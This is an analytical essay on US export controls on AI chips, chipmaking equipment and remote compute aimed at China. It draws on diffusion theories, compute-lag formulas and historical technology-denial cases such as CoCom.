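# The limits of controlling technology diffusion and the US-China AI race

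## How US controls on AI technology work

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending specified goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses. Governments have long controlled exports of weapons and the machines that help make them. Since October 2022, the United States has applied export controls to artificial intelligence. It restricts sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, the equipment that makes them, and the fast memory they need.

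The policy depends on the belief that a government can slow diffusion, the spread of a technology between states or through an economy, and so may keep its lead over a rival. If the technology spreads anyway, the lead is short and the exporting country's companies lose sales for little benefit. People in Washington and in the AI industry often describe US-China relations in AI as a race. Whether that description fits depends a lot on how long a lead can last.

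Most of the rules concern hardware. AI developers need large amounts of compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, usually measured in chips, operations or electrical power. Hardware is easier to control than algorithms, which can be emailed abroad, because server racks have to go through customs and very few companies can make the chips inside them.

### The supply chain and its chokepoints

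A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that a state can deny others access to it. The AI supply chain has several, most of them in the United States or allied countries.

Chipmaking equipment is the first point of control. A chip factory uses light to print circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer in layers, and between printings it deposits, etches and inspects thin films of material. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Three US companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Japan's Tokyo Electron are the leading makers of most other tools. A government can refuse export licences for new machines. It can also cut off spare parts and servicing, and a factory cannot keep machines this complex running for long without the supplier's engineers.

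Nvidia dominates AI chip design. Its graphics processing units (GPUs), originally made for video games, now do most of the world's AI computing. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, compared Nvidia's best chips year by year with those of its US competitors AMD and Intel. They found that the gap has narrowed, but not by enough to undermine Nvidia's position, partly because its programming platform, CUDA, is more efficient and works with more outside software than the alternatives. Because Nvidia is a US company, the US government can regulate it directly.

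Nvidia owns no chip factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of its AI chips. TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips other companies design. A state that wants to keep advanced chips from a rival therefore has to control what foundries make and for whom. Otherwise a Chinese designer could order its own chips from a foundry.

Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds data to the chip fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all of it. Since December 2024, the United States has controlled HBM as a separate product if it moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of stack area. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, this generally restricts everything newer than the eight-year-old HBM2 standard. This control does not cover memory already packaged with a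 processor, so a chip weak enough to escape the chip controls can include very good memory.

After fabrication, the chips go into servers and the servers into data centres. Server makers, distributors and data-centre operators do business in dozens of countries, and no single company sees the whole route. Diversion happens at this stage, when controlled goods are moved to a user or place that their licence or the law does not allow. Smuggling is deliberate diversion. Governments can respond by requiring licences for particular countries, making sellers check who their customers are, and inspecting sites.

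A company that cannot buy chips can rent them through remote access, using them over a network without the hardware crossing a border. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the world market for such cloud services, though many smaller firms also rent out Nvidia chips. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Tang and Tran (2026) describe the cloud as "a path of least resistance" for companies under restriction. They also see an advantage for regulators, because cloud providers already meter each customer's use for billing and can cut a customer off at once, which no one can do after a chip has shipped.

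Models are the last stage of the chain and the hardest to control. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the strongest models, while Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, whose weights (trained parameters) anyone with enough hardware can download and run. A model's weights are a file that can be copied at almost no cost. A government can ban the export of unpublished weights or limit who abroad may use a model, as with the June 2026 restriction on foreign access to Anthropic's models. But a rival who can only query a model can still train another model on its outputs, a method called distillation, which passes on some of the original model's abilities.

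### Licences, and how they reach goods made abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS publishes a list of controlled items and a separate Entity List of companies and organisations that face extra restrictions. It also sorts countries into groups, of which Country Group D:5 matters most for AI. This group contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The chip rules treat Macau the same way.

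A licence requirement does not necessarily ban exports, and how strict it is depends on the policy officials follow when they review applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse an application unless the applicant shows them a reason to approve it, whereas under case-by-case review they start with no default answer. In *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, expect that the switch from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review will lead officials to approve at least some applications, depending on the exporter, the customer, the end users and the officials' view of national security.

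Case-by-case review may also mean very few approvals. When BIS moved one class of chips to case-by-case review in January 2026, it required exporters to certify that their sales would not make US customers wait longer. Senator Elizabeth Warren welcomed the condition. She argued that American demand for AI chips far exceeded supply, so BIS would not approve any licences if it acted in good faith.

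The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. It lets the US regulate sales between two foreign companies, over which national law ordinarily has little power. For example, if TSMC makes an Nvidia chip in Taiwan and a distributor ships it to Thailand, the distributor may need a US licence even though the chip has never been in the United States. TSMC made the chip with American machines and software, which makes it a "direct product" of US technology. The rule also covers a chip that a Chinese company designs for itself and orders from TSMC. Foreign companies comply because they depend on American suppliers and customers and could lose both.

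The rule's limits are as much political as legal. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains that BIS added two more foreign direct product rules in December 2024, including one for chipmaking equipment. That rule exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which run their own export controls on such machines. Washington has therefore relied on the Dutch government's consent to control the most important chokepoint.

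### Total processing performance

To control powerful chips and leave ordinary ones alone, the rules need a number. They use total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's power: its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. The legal definition is

TPP = 2 × MAC TOPS × bit length

where MAC TOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. A multiply-accumulate step is one multiplication followed by one addition, the basic arithmetic of AI. The factor of two is there because each step counts as two operations.

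Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840, or roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers the chip runs about twice as fast, at 1,980 trillion operations per second, but its TPP is the same (1,980 × 8 = 15,840). Multiplying by bit length prevents a seller from changing a chip's legal status by quoting its speed on longer or shorter numbers. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. The calculation excludes the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data, a feature that often doubles advertised figures.

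The January 2026 rule offers case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000, which includes the H200, at 15,840. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies when the aggregate TPP for a data centre's Chinese customers exceeds 12,000,000, equivalent to about 760 H200s. By Del Sozzo and colleagues' comparison, Nvidia's newer B300 has 3.54 times the TPP of the H200, or about 56,000, so around 215 of them are enough to reach that threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand of Nvidia's H800 chips for the models that made it famous. The H800 matches the H200 in 16-bit speed, so 2,000 of them would have an aggregate TPP of nearly 32 million.

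TPP doesn't measure memory or how quickly chips exchange data with one another, and large training runs depend on both. In October 2022, BIS required a licence only for chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical to its A100 and H100 but had slower connections, and sold them legally in China for a year before BIS dropped the connection-speed test.

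It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. Without it, a manufacturer could split one powerful processor into several small ones that each stayed below the limit. The strictest category now covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of at least 5.92. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fall outside this category. Its TPP is about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H200's.

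### US policy from 2022 to 2026

| Date | Measure | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First AI chip controls | Licences for sales to China of advanced chips, and of equipment for making them |
| October 2023 | Two revised rules | End of legal A800 and H800 sales; wider equipment controls |
| December 2024 | Memory and equipment rules | New control on HBM; two more foreign direct product rules; 140 additions to the Entity List |
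| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licensing of advanced chips; first control on the weights of closed models; compliance due from 15 May |
| April to August 2025 | H20 reversals | Licence requirement for the H20 in April; promise of licences in July; deal in August giving the US government 15% of the revenue |
| 13 May 2025 | Non-enforcement decision | BIS announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
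| 15 January 2026 | H200 rule | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar or weaker chips going to China |
| May 2026 | Guidance on subsidiaries | Guidance on sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies; five more countries under chip licensing; formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule |

Until January 2025, US controls kept moving in the same direction. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented its October 2023 equipment rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), as a revision of the measures it had taken a year earlier. The December 2024 package extended the same approach to more tools and to memory. It added eight entries to the control list and changed eight others, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced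 Computing* (2024).

The AI Diffusion Rule went much further, requiring licences for advanced chips worldwide. It also reached the last stage of the supply chain, with a new control on the weights of closed models, which developers keep to themselves (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). The Biden administration issued the rule in its last days in office. Two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters had to guess which parts still applied.

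The US government stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, promised in July to allow them again, and in August agreed to let them go ahead in return for a share of the proceeds. On 8 December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a far more powerful chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that before this change, the best chip available in the United States was 23.6 times as powerful, measured by TPP, as the best chip Nvidia could legally export to China. Allowing the H200 cut that ratio to 3.54, the same as it would have been under the original 2022 rule.

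The H200 rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets many conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent US laboratory must test samples before export. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China and seven other places. Only exports from the United States qualify, while shipments from a third country still face a presumption of denial. The chips must therefore go from Taiwan to an American laboratory before going to China, and the government charges a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States.

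The restriction on H200s applies to Chinese-owned companies wherever they are, and the January rule relaxed it only for chips going to China itself. A Chinese company that wants H200s therefore gets case-by-case review for a data centre in China but faces a presumption of denial for one in Malaysia.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

These controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips that someone else owned. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed that view in 2014, so a data centre in Southeast Asia could legally buy Nvidia chips and lease them to a Chinese developer that was not allowed to own them.

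The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) creates an end-use control, which depends on what the buyer will do with a product. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of compute to a company with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. "Significant" means more than the 12,000,000 TPP worked out above. Officials review applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

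Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies several features that make the control hard to evade. Data centres count as one if their operator networks them to share work and data as a unified whole. A data centre that bought its chips for permitted customers and later takes on Chinese customers above the threshold then needs a licence. The rule still applies if a seller builds the chips into a foreign-made product. In the discussions that Tang and Tran reported nine months earlier, experts had warned that a developer able to split a job across ten clusters could force regulators to set their threshold ten times lower. Counting linked sites together partly addresses that concern, but a customer who rents small amounts from several unconnected providers could still stay below the threshold at each.

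Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they wish to continue. Those that do not will "face future export restrictions". The rule also contains claims about whether some past arrangements of this kind were legal, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

The rule extends the licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US or with a US parent can still receive chips in those countries without a licence, as long as the seller reports the shipments. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export control system. Another provision gives chip designers in restricted countries fewer ways to show a foundry that their product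 is not a controlled AI chip.

Finally, the rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, which BIS never enforced. The weights of closed models therefore no longer have a control of their own. The chip controls still apply worldwide through their foreign direct product rule, and hardware is now subject to tighter rules than before.

### Bills before Congress

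The November rule puts conditions on the chip because BIS has clear authority over goods. Its authority over the rental service is less certain, especially when the chips never leave the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler of New York introduced in 2025, would settle the matter by extending export control law to cloud computing services. The House of Representatives has passed it, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) noted in mid-November, but it has not become law.

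The MATCH Act deals with the other end of the supply chain, where the United States needs its allies' consent. The bill, which has support from both parties, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China, with up to $9 billion of sales at stake, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government objects to Washington making that decision for it and called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Congress may not finish with the bill until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (8 December 2026).

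### What a control can be for

People who disagree about whether export controls work often have different aims in mind. A control may be meant to stop a rival, delay it or raise its costs, and each aim requires different evidence of success.

A control stops a rival only if it keeps the rival from getting the technology for as long as the control lasts. This is hard to achieve, since one good domestic substitute or one reliable smuggling route is enough to make it fail. A control can also delay a rival that will eventually get the technology. The delay is measured in months or years, and its value depends on what the leading country does with the time.

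Some controls let a rival keep pace but make it use more money, electricity or engineers' time. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures show that the B300 delivers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar of purchase price as the H20, but only 2.57 times as much as the H200. Approval of the H200 therefore roughly doubled the TPP that a Chinese buyer could legally get per dollar. A smuggled chip that sells for twice its normal price is a failure for a policy meant to stop China's progress, but a modest success for one meant to make that progress more expensive.

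US officials have not settled on one goal for the controls. Squire Patton Boggs describes the December 2024 rules as aimed at delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its chip industry. When the Bureau of Industry and Security made H200 exports to China possible a year later, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler gave a commercial reason, saying in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Tang and Tran consider it unresolved whether Washington wants to cap China's abilities, slow their growth or only influence the conditions in which they develop.

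Three broader terms come up throughout the debate:

- **Decoupling** is deliberately cutting the technological and economic ties between two countries, in whole or in chosen sectors. A complete ban on AI chip sales would be decoupling in one sector, even if trade in everything else went on as before.
- **Managed competition** is rivalry kept within agreed or understood limits, with narrow restrictions, continued trade and standing channels of communication. A government following it might withhold its best chips, sell weaker ones under licence and hold regular talks with its rival about AI accidents.
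- **Race framing** means describing AI development as a contest between states that one will win by arriving first. It is a way of talking about the rivalry, and people who favour quite different policies use it.

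## Theories of how technology spreads between states

International relations scholars long assumed that a rising state could catch up cheaply. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron described an "advantage of backwardness", in which a latecomer copies what the leader paid to develop and avoids the leader's mistakes. If he was right, export controls work against a strong tendency for latecomers to catch up. Later scholars found that latecomers often fail, but they disagree about why. Some emphasise money and organisation, while others emphasise know-how or the skills of the wider workforce. The cause matters for policy because a government can withhold a machine far more easily than it can shrink a rival's budget or close its engineering schools.

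### Money and organisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that who adopts a military innovation depends on its financial intensity and the organisational capital it requires. Financial intensity is how much money adoption takes. Organisational capital is an armed force's ability to change how it recruits, trains and fights. Under this adoption-capacity theory, expensive innovations favour rich states, and innovations that upset established careers and routines favour newcomers.

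Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation. Britain's navy invented the carrier in 1918 but expected its planes to spot for battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned it into a mobile airfield. Most other navies chose submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter carriers instead of building their own. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but required less reorganisation, and more states could build them as knowledge spread and the price fell. The *Dreadnought*, a British battleship of 1906 that made every earlier one obsolete, helped Germany gain on Britain because Germany had a smaller old fleet to protect. Horowitz also applied the theory to suicide bombing, which costs little but disrupts the group that adopts it. Al-Qaeda adopted it, while older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not.

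Criticism has weakened the last case, suicide bombing, the most. Horowitz tested it statistically on 233 terrorist groups, using a group's age to measure how rigid it was. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two specialists in military technology, object in their *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* that he counted age from a group's founding to 2006, even if the group had dissolved after a year. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the apparent effect of youth may be an effect of the war on terror. Horowitz also treated every group that did not adopt the tactic as unable to, when some may not have wanted it. When the Gillis added a measure of incentive (how mechanised the enemy's army was), the effect of age lost statistical significance in seven of nine tests. They still accept that organisation limits the spread of military innovations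 in general, and found that it does so for drones, so their criticism weakens this case more than the whole theory.

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine more than to any weapon. Under this theory, AI should spread quickly and the first mover should gain little if private companies drive progress and military uses stay close to civilian ones. Leads should last longer if the important military uses come out of defence research, or if compute becomes too expensive for all but the richest states and companies.

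Today AI is commercial but extremely expensive. Leading US developers will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. That would keep most countries away from the frontier, but China can afford it. In Horowitz's terms, chip controls are meant to raise the financial intensity of AI for China.

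### Complexity and tacit knowledge

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that modern weapons have become too complex to copy cheaply. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Software grew from 1,000 lines in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015, and a small mistake in any line can ground the plane.

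An imitator needs what economists call absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, test sites, skilled workers and past projects that let it understand someone else's design. It also needs tacit knowledge, the know-how gained by practice that blueprints and papers do not convey. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so one defector could bring only a fraction of what they knew. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. The United States spent ten years and over $90 million relearning how to make a material for its nuclear warheads, because few records survived and almost all the experts had left.

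The Gillis compare two attempts to copy foreign weapons. Germany matched the *Dreadnought* in three to five years, although its navy had ignored early intelligence about the ship and held back research on turbines. German firms could apply their civilian skills in steel and chemicals directly to armour and shells. China had much more help in copying the American F-22 stealth fighter. Its hackers gained access to some fifty terabytes of Pentagon data, including stealth fighter designs, and its engineers had the wreck of an American stealth aircraft and partnerships with Western aerospace companies. It also spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. Yet the engine intended for China's J-20 exploded in a ground test, and the fighter entered service in 2017, after some twenty years of work, with older, underpowered engines.

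Political scientists commonly objected that a determined state will find a way to get the technology. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Mauro Gilli replied that China had wanted good engines since the 1980s and paid heavily for them. His reply addresses the point about determination, but because the case study ends in 2018, it is good evidence of a long delay and only weak evidence that the delay is permanent.

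A rival also may not need to copy the best weapon. In *Stealth and Scale*, Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) observe that precise weapons are "now much more widely available to weak powers" and often cheap enough to use in large numbers. Gady made a similar point about anti-ship missiles, which cost around $1 million or less and threaten a $13 billion aircraft carrier. Mauro Gilli called the objection valid but noted that China also builds carriers, fighters and submarines, so it evidently does not think missiles are enough.

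Robert Farley's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) raises the objection that matters most for export controls. Farley argues that governments impose legal restrictions because technical barriers are not high enough by themselves. Legal and technical barriers can still reinforce each other, because when a product is hard to make, a government only has to stop its rival from buying it.

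AI includes technologies of both kinds. The spread of AI models looks more like that of the *Dreadnought*. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Chipmaking equipment looks more like the jet engine. It has tiny tolerances and thousands of interacting parts, and the few companies that build it have spent decades learning how. The Gillis' theory thus predicts a lasting lead in chipmaking equipment but only a short one in AI models.

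### Spreading a technology through an economy

*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, focuses more on how countries use technology than on how they copy it. Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which are useful in most industries. He argues that a country's power depends more on spreading such a technology across its whole economy than on inventing it first. Spreading it takes many engineers of ordinary skill who can adapt it to each industry, so the spread depends on how a country educates and trains people.

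His evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. Britain pulled ahead in the first because it had many mechanics who could adapt machinery to different trades, while France was stronger in elite scientific training. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine tools across its factories. Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s without overtaking the United States, which put computers to wider use.

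For AI, the argument implies that a country with good models in most of its offices, factories and hospitals will gain more than one with the best model but few users. A one-year lead at the frontier would matter little. The Internet Governance Project, an academic group that opposes the chip controls, uses Ding's book to argue that the AI race has no finish line for the United States to reach first.

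Ding's cases took decades, however, and none involved a technology that could give its first owner a sudden and decisive advantage. Some supporters of controls expect AI to give such an advantage. According to the Internet Governance Project, the AI Diffusion Rule rested on a belief that superintelligence was imminent and would bring supreme power to whoever built it first. The Project rejects that belief, but three cases of slow economic change cannot disprove it. Ding's theory could also support chip controls, because running AI models across an economy takes many chips, and a shortage could slow the diffusion that Ding considers decisive.

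### What makes a technology controllable

A government can control a technology more easily if few companies supply it, as at the chokepoints in chipmaking. Bulky goods are hard to move secretly, and outsiders can count goods whose production is visible. If production depends on tacit knowledge, someone who steals or buys the technology cannot easily start making it. If substitutes take a long time to develop, the control has time to take effect.

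*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that regulators concentrate on compute because they can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, which is much harder with data, algorithms or trained models. But the stages of the AI supply chain differ widely.

| Technology | Suppliers | Physical bulk | Visible production | Tacit knowledge | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
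| Chipmaking machines | One to a handful | Very large | Yes | Essential for making and servicing | Many years |
| AI chips | Few designers, one main foundry | Small | At the factory, much less after sale | Essential for making, less for using | Years |
| Rented compute | Many | Large sites, but no shipment to the user | Site visible, user often hidden | Little | Days or weeks |
| Algorithms | Many | None | No | Some | Months |
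| Model weights | One owner until release or theft | None | No | Little once copied | Months |

Chipmaking machines have all five properties. A rival that lacks them can also do less with stolen designs for other products. Gilli and Gilli recount that Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

Chips are hard to make, but a buyer can run them without the maker's permission. Export controls depend on governments being able to check where chips end up, and Ansari points out that the controls themselves provide no way to do so. One proposed remedy is a meter inside each chip that counts its operations. By an estimate Ansari cites, developing the meter would take 18 months to four years, and getting it into enough chips would take another four years. Chipmaking may be less concentrated by then.

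Large data centres that rent out compute are easy to detect because they draw a lot of power, but electricity readings can't show whether a customer is training AI or running a climate simulation. Operators have more information, and Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power and network use, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. The November 2026 rule therefore relies on sellers and operators, but a customer they refuse can still look for another provider.

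**Algorithms** have almost none of these properties. Companies protect them by keeping them secret. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Ideas still spread when researchers change employers, and separate teams sometimes arrive at the same method.

Model weights start with one owner, who can control them until someone copies them. A copy contains the results of the developer's tacit knowledge, so a thief does not have to learn how to train the model. Once the owner publishes the weights, nobody can recall them.

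A rival usually has several ways to get what it wants, and Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a simple way to think about them. Commey's model concerns the withholding of AI models, where the routes include theft, distillation, access through intermediaries and foreign releases. Suppose each route has a constant yearly rate of success, λ. If the routes are independent, their rates add up:

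expected wait = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)

A route that would take two years on average has a rate of 0.5 per year. With two such routes open, the expected wait is one year, and closing one doubles it. With four open, the wait is six months, and closing one adds only two months. The same reasoning applies to chips that a buyer could smuggle, rent or replace. Real routes are not independent, since one policy change can open or close several at once, but the arithmetic shows why a well-enforced control can achieve little when it covers only one of several routes.

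### Rising compute efficiency

Even if a control closed every route, a rival could do more each year with the compute it already had. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model this process. A developer's spending *i* buys an amount of compute *b*, and the compute produces a model with performance *p*:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

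The function f_h stands for the price-performance of hardware and f_a for the efficiency of algorithms, both of which improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

This improvement has two effects. Under the access effect, the price of any level of performance falls, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, any budget buys better performance, including the largest. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each of whose spending stays constant over time. The large investor is the first to reach a new ability. The company reaches it after more efficiency gains, and eventually the individual does too, but by then the large investor has moved on to abilities that neither of the others can reach.

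So a particular ability can spread everywhere while the same actor stays ahead. An export control raises the price of compute for one country, which delays its developers in reaching a given ability but does not remove the access effect. Export controls will therefore probably fail to keep a specific dangerous ability from a rival permanently, but they can help preserve a lead for as long as the gap in compute lasts.

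Pilz and colleagues describe several factors that affect how long a leader's advantage lasts and how much it is worth. The leader loses its advantage where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, where software passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s. But in direct contests such as financial trading, even a tiny advantage can be valuable. Leaders can also extend their lead by spending more, and training costs rose from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. A leader that publishes its model's weights, or loses them to a spy, lets others use the model without paying to train it.

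### How long a compute lead lasts

A simple formula turns a gap in compute into a gap in time. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Suppose the leader has *r* times as much of it as the rival, and the leader's total grows by a factor of *g* each year. The rival now has what the leader had *L* years ago, where g^L = r. Taking logarithms gives

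L = ln r / ln g

If the leader's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a rival with the same algorithms and a tenth of the compute is ln 10 / ln 12 = 0.93 years behind, or about 11 months.

A tenfold gap in compute spending is realistic for some companies. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. China also has much larger technology companies than these two, so the national gap may be different.

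The twelvefold growth rate is illustrative but close to published estimates. Ansari gives a doubling time of about six months for the compute used to train frontier models, which means fourfold growth a year. EA Crux Project's *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*, a secondary compilation, gives a doubling time of eight months for algorithmic efficiency, or about 2.8-fold growth a year. Multiplying the two rates gives 11.3-fold growth a year and a lag of just over 11 months. The range for the algorithmic doubling time is wide, from five to 14 months, and gives lags of about nine to 14 months. Both growth rates are long-run trends, and growth in 2026 may be faster or slower.

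| Case | Yearly growth (*g*) | Effective gap (*r*) | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 12 | 10 | 11 months |
| Published growth estimates | 11.3 | 10 | 11 months |
| Slower growth | 4 | 10 | 20 months |
| Rival's algorithms need three times the compute | 12 | 30 | 16 months |
| Distillation cuts the rival's needs to a third | 12 | 3.3 | 6 months |
| Compute gap widens to a hundredfold | 12 | 100 | 22 months |

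A rival's lag in time grows when progress slows, even if the rival is no further behind in compute. In a fast-moving field, a lag of a few months can correspond to a large difference in resources.

The algorithms case is harder to estimate because some improvements only help at large scale. In tests on small language models, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that improvements that work at any scale were equivalent to having up to 3.5 times the compute. Others made the smallest models worse and caught up with the baseline only as the models grew. If frontier models follow the same pattern, a rival with less compute gains less from the same published methods, and its effective gap is more than tenfold. The experiments were far too small to show how much larger the gap would be.

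Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation could cut the compute the rival needs severalfold, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. The rival also needs time to use what it learns, since a new training run may take three months.

If the leader's effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the rival's eightfold, the ratio between them grows by half each year and the rival falls about two months further behind. Epoch AI expects export controls and the American building boom to help widen the gap over the next two or three years, but is much less sure about the longer term.

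Actual lags can differ greatly from the formula's result. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with about a tenth of the compute of OpenAI's o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative. R1 followed o1 within months, well under the 11 months the formula gives. Reasoning was a new method that brought unusually large gains, and every developer was still learning how to use it.

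### What theory cannot settle

The formula measures a lag in compute, but abilities do not rise smoothly with compute. Pilz and colleagues note that some appear suddenly once a model passes a threshold. A rival 11 months behind might completely lack an important new ability, or it might already have everything it needs for a task where performance has reached its ceiling. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the actual models.

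Theory also cannot predict how hard a rival will try to find a substitute. In Commey's model, an actor puts more effort into this when access is worth more to it. Chip controls likewise give Chinese companies more reason to buy domestic chips when they cannot get Nvidia's. The controls therefore slow China now but may speed up its own industry later. Which effect is larger depends on factories, prices and engineers.

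It is hardest to predict whether AI will start to accelerate its own development, which would undermine the lag formula's assumption that the leader's growth rate does not depend on its lead. Epoch AI expects leading companies to use their best models to speed up research, perhaps noticeably already and probably much more within a few years. The leader could then pull further ahead even if the gap in chips stayed the same, and an 11-month delay would matter much more than it did in any of the historical cases.

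## Historical cases of technology denial

Four past attempts by governments to deny technology to rivals are documented well enough to compare with the theories. Western countries restricted sales of industrial technology to the Soviet bloc for 45 years. The United States limited exports of fast computers and, separately, of encryption software. Supplier countries have tried to stop the spread of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium.

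### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on what not to sell to communist countries. Its members were most NATO countries, Japan and, later, Australia. They signed no treaty, because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Officials met in Paris to negotiate lists of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The lists covered computers, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment.

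Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* is a history of how the allies coordinated these controls. The allies never fully agreed on how much to restrict, and American officials generally wanted broader limits than the Europeans did (Mastanduno 1990, *CoCom and American Export Control Policy*). In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) judge that the system worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when it covered a narrow set of militarily important goods, and less well afterwards.

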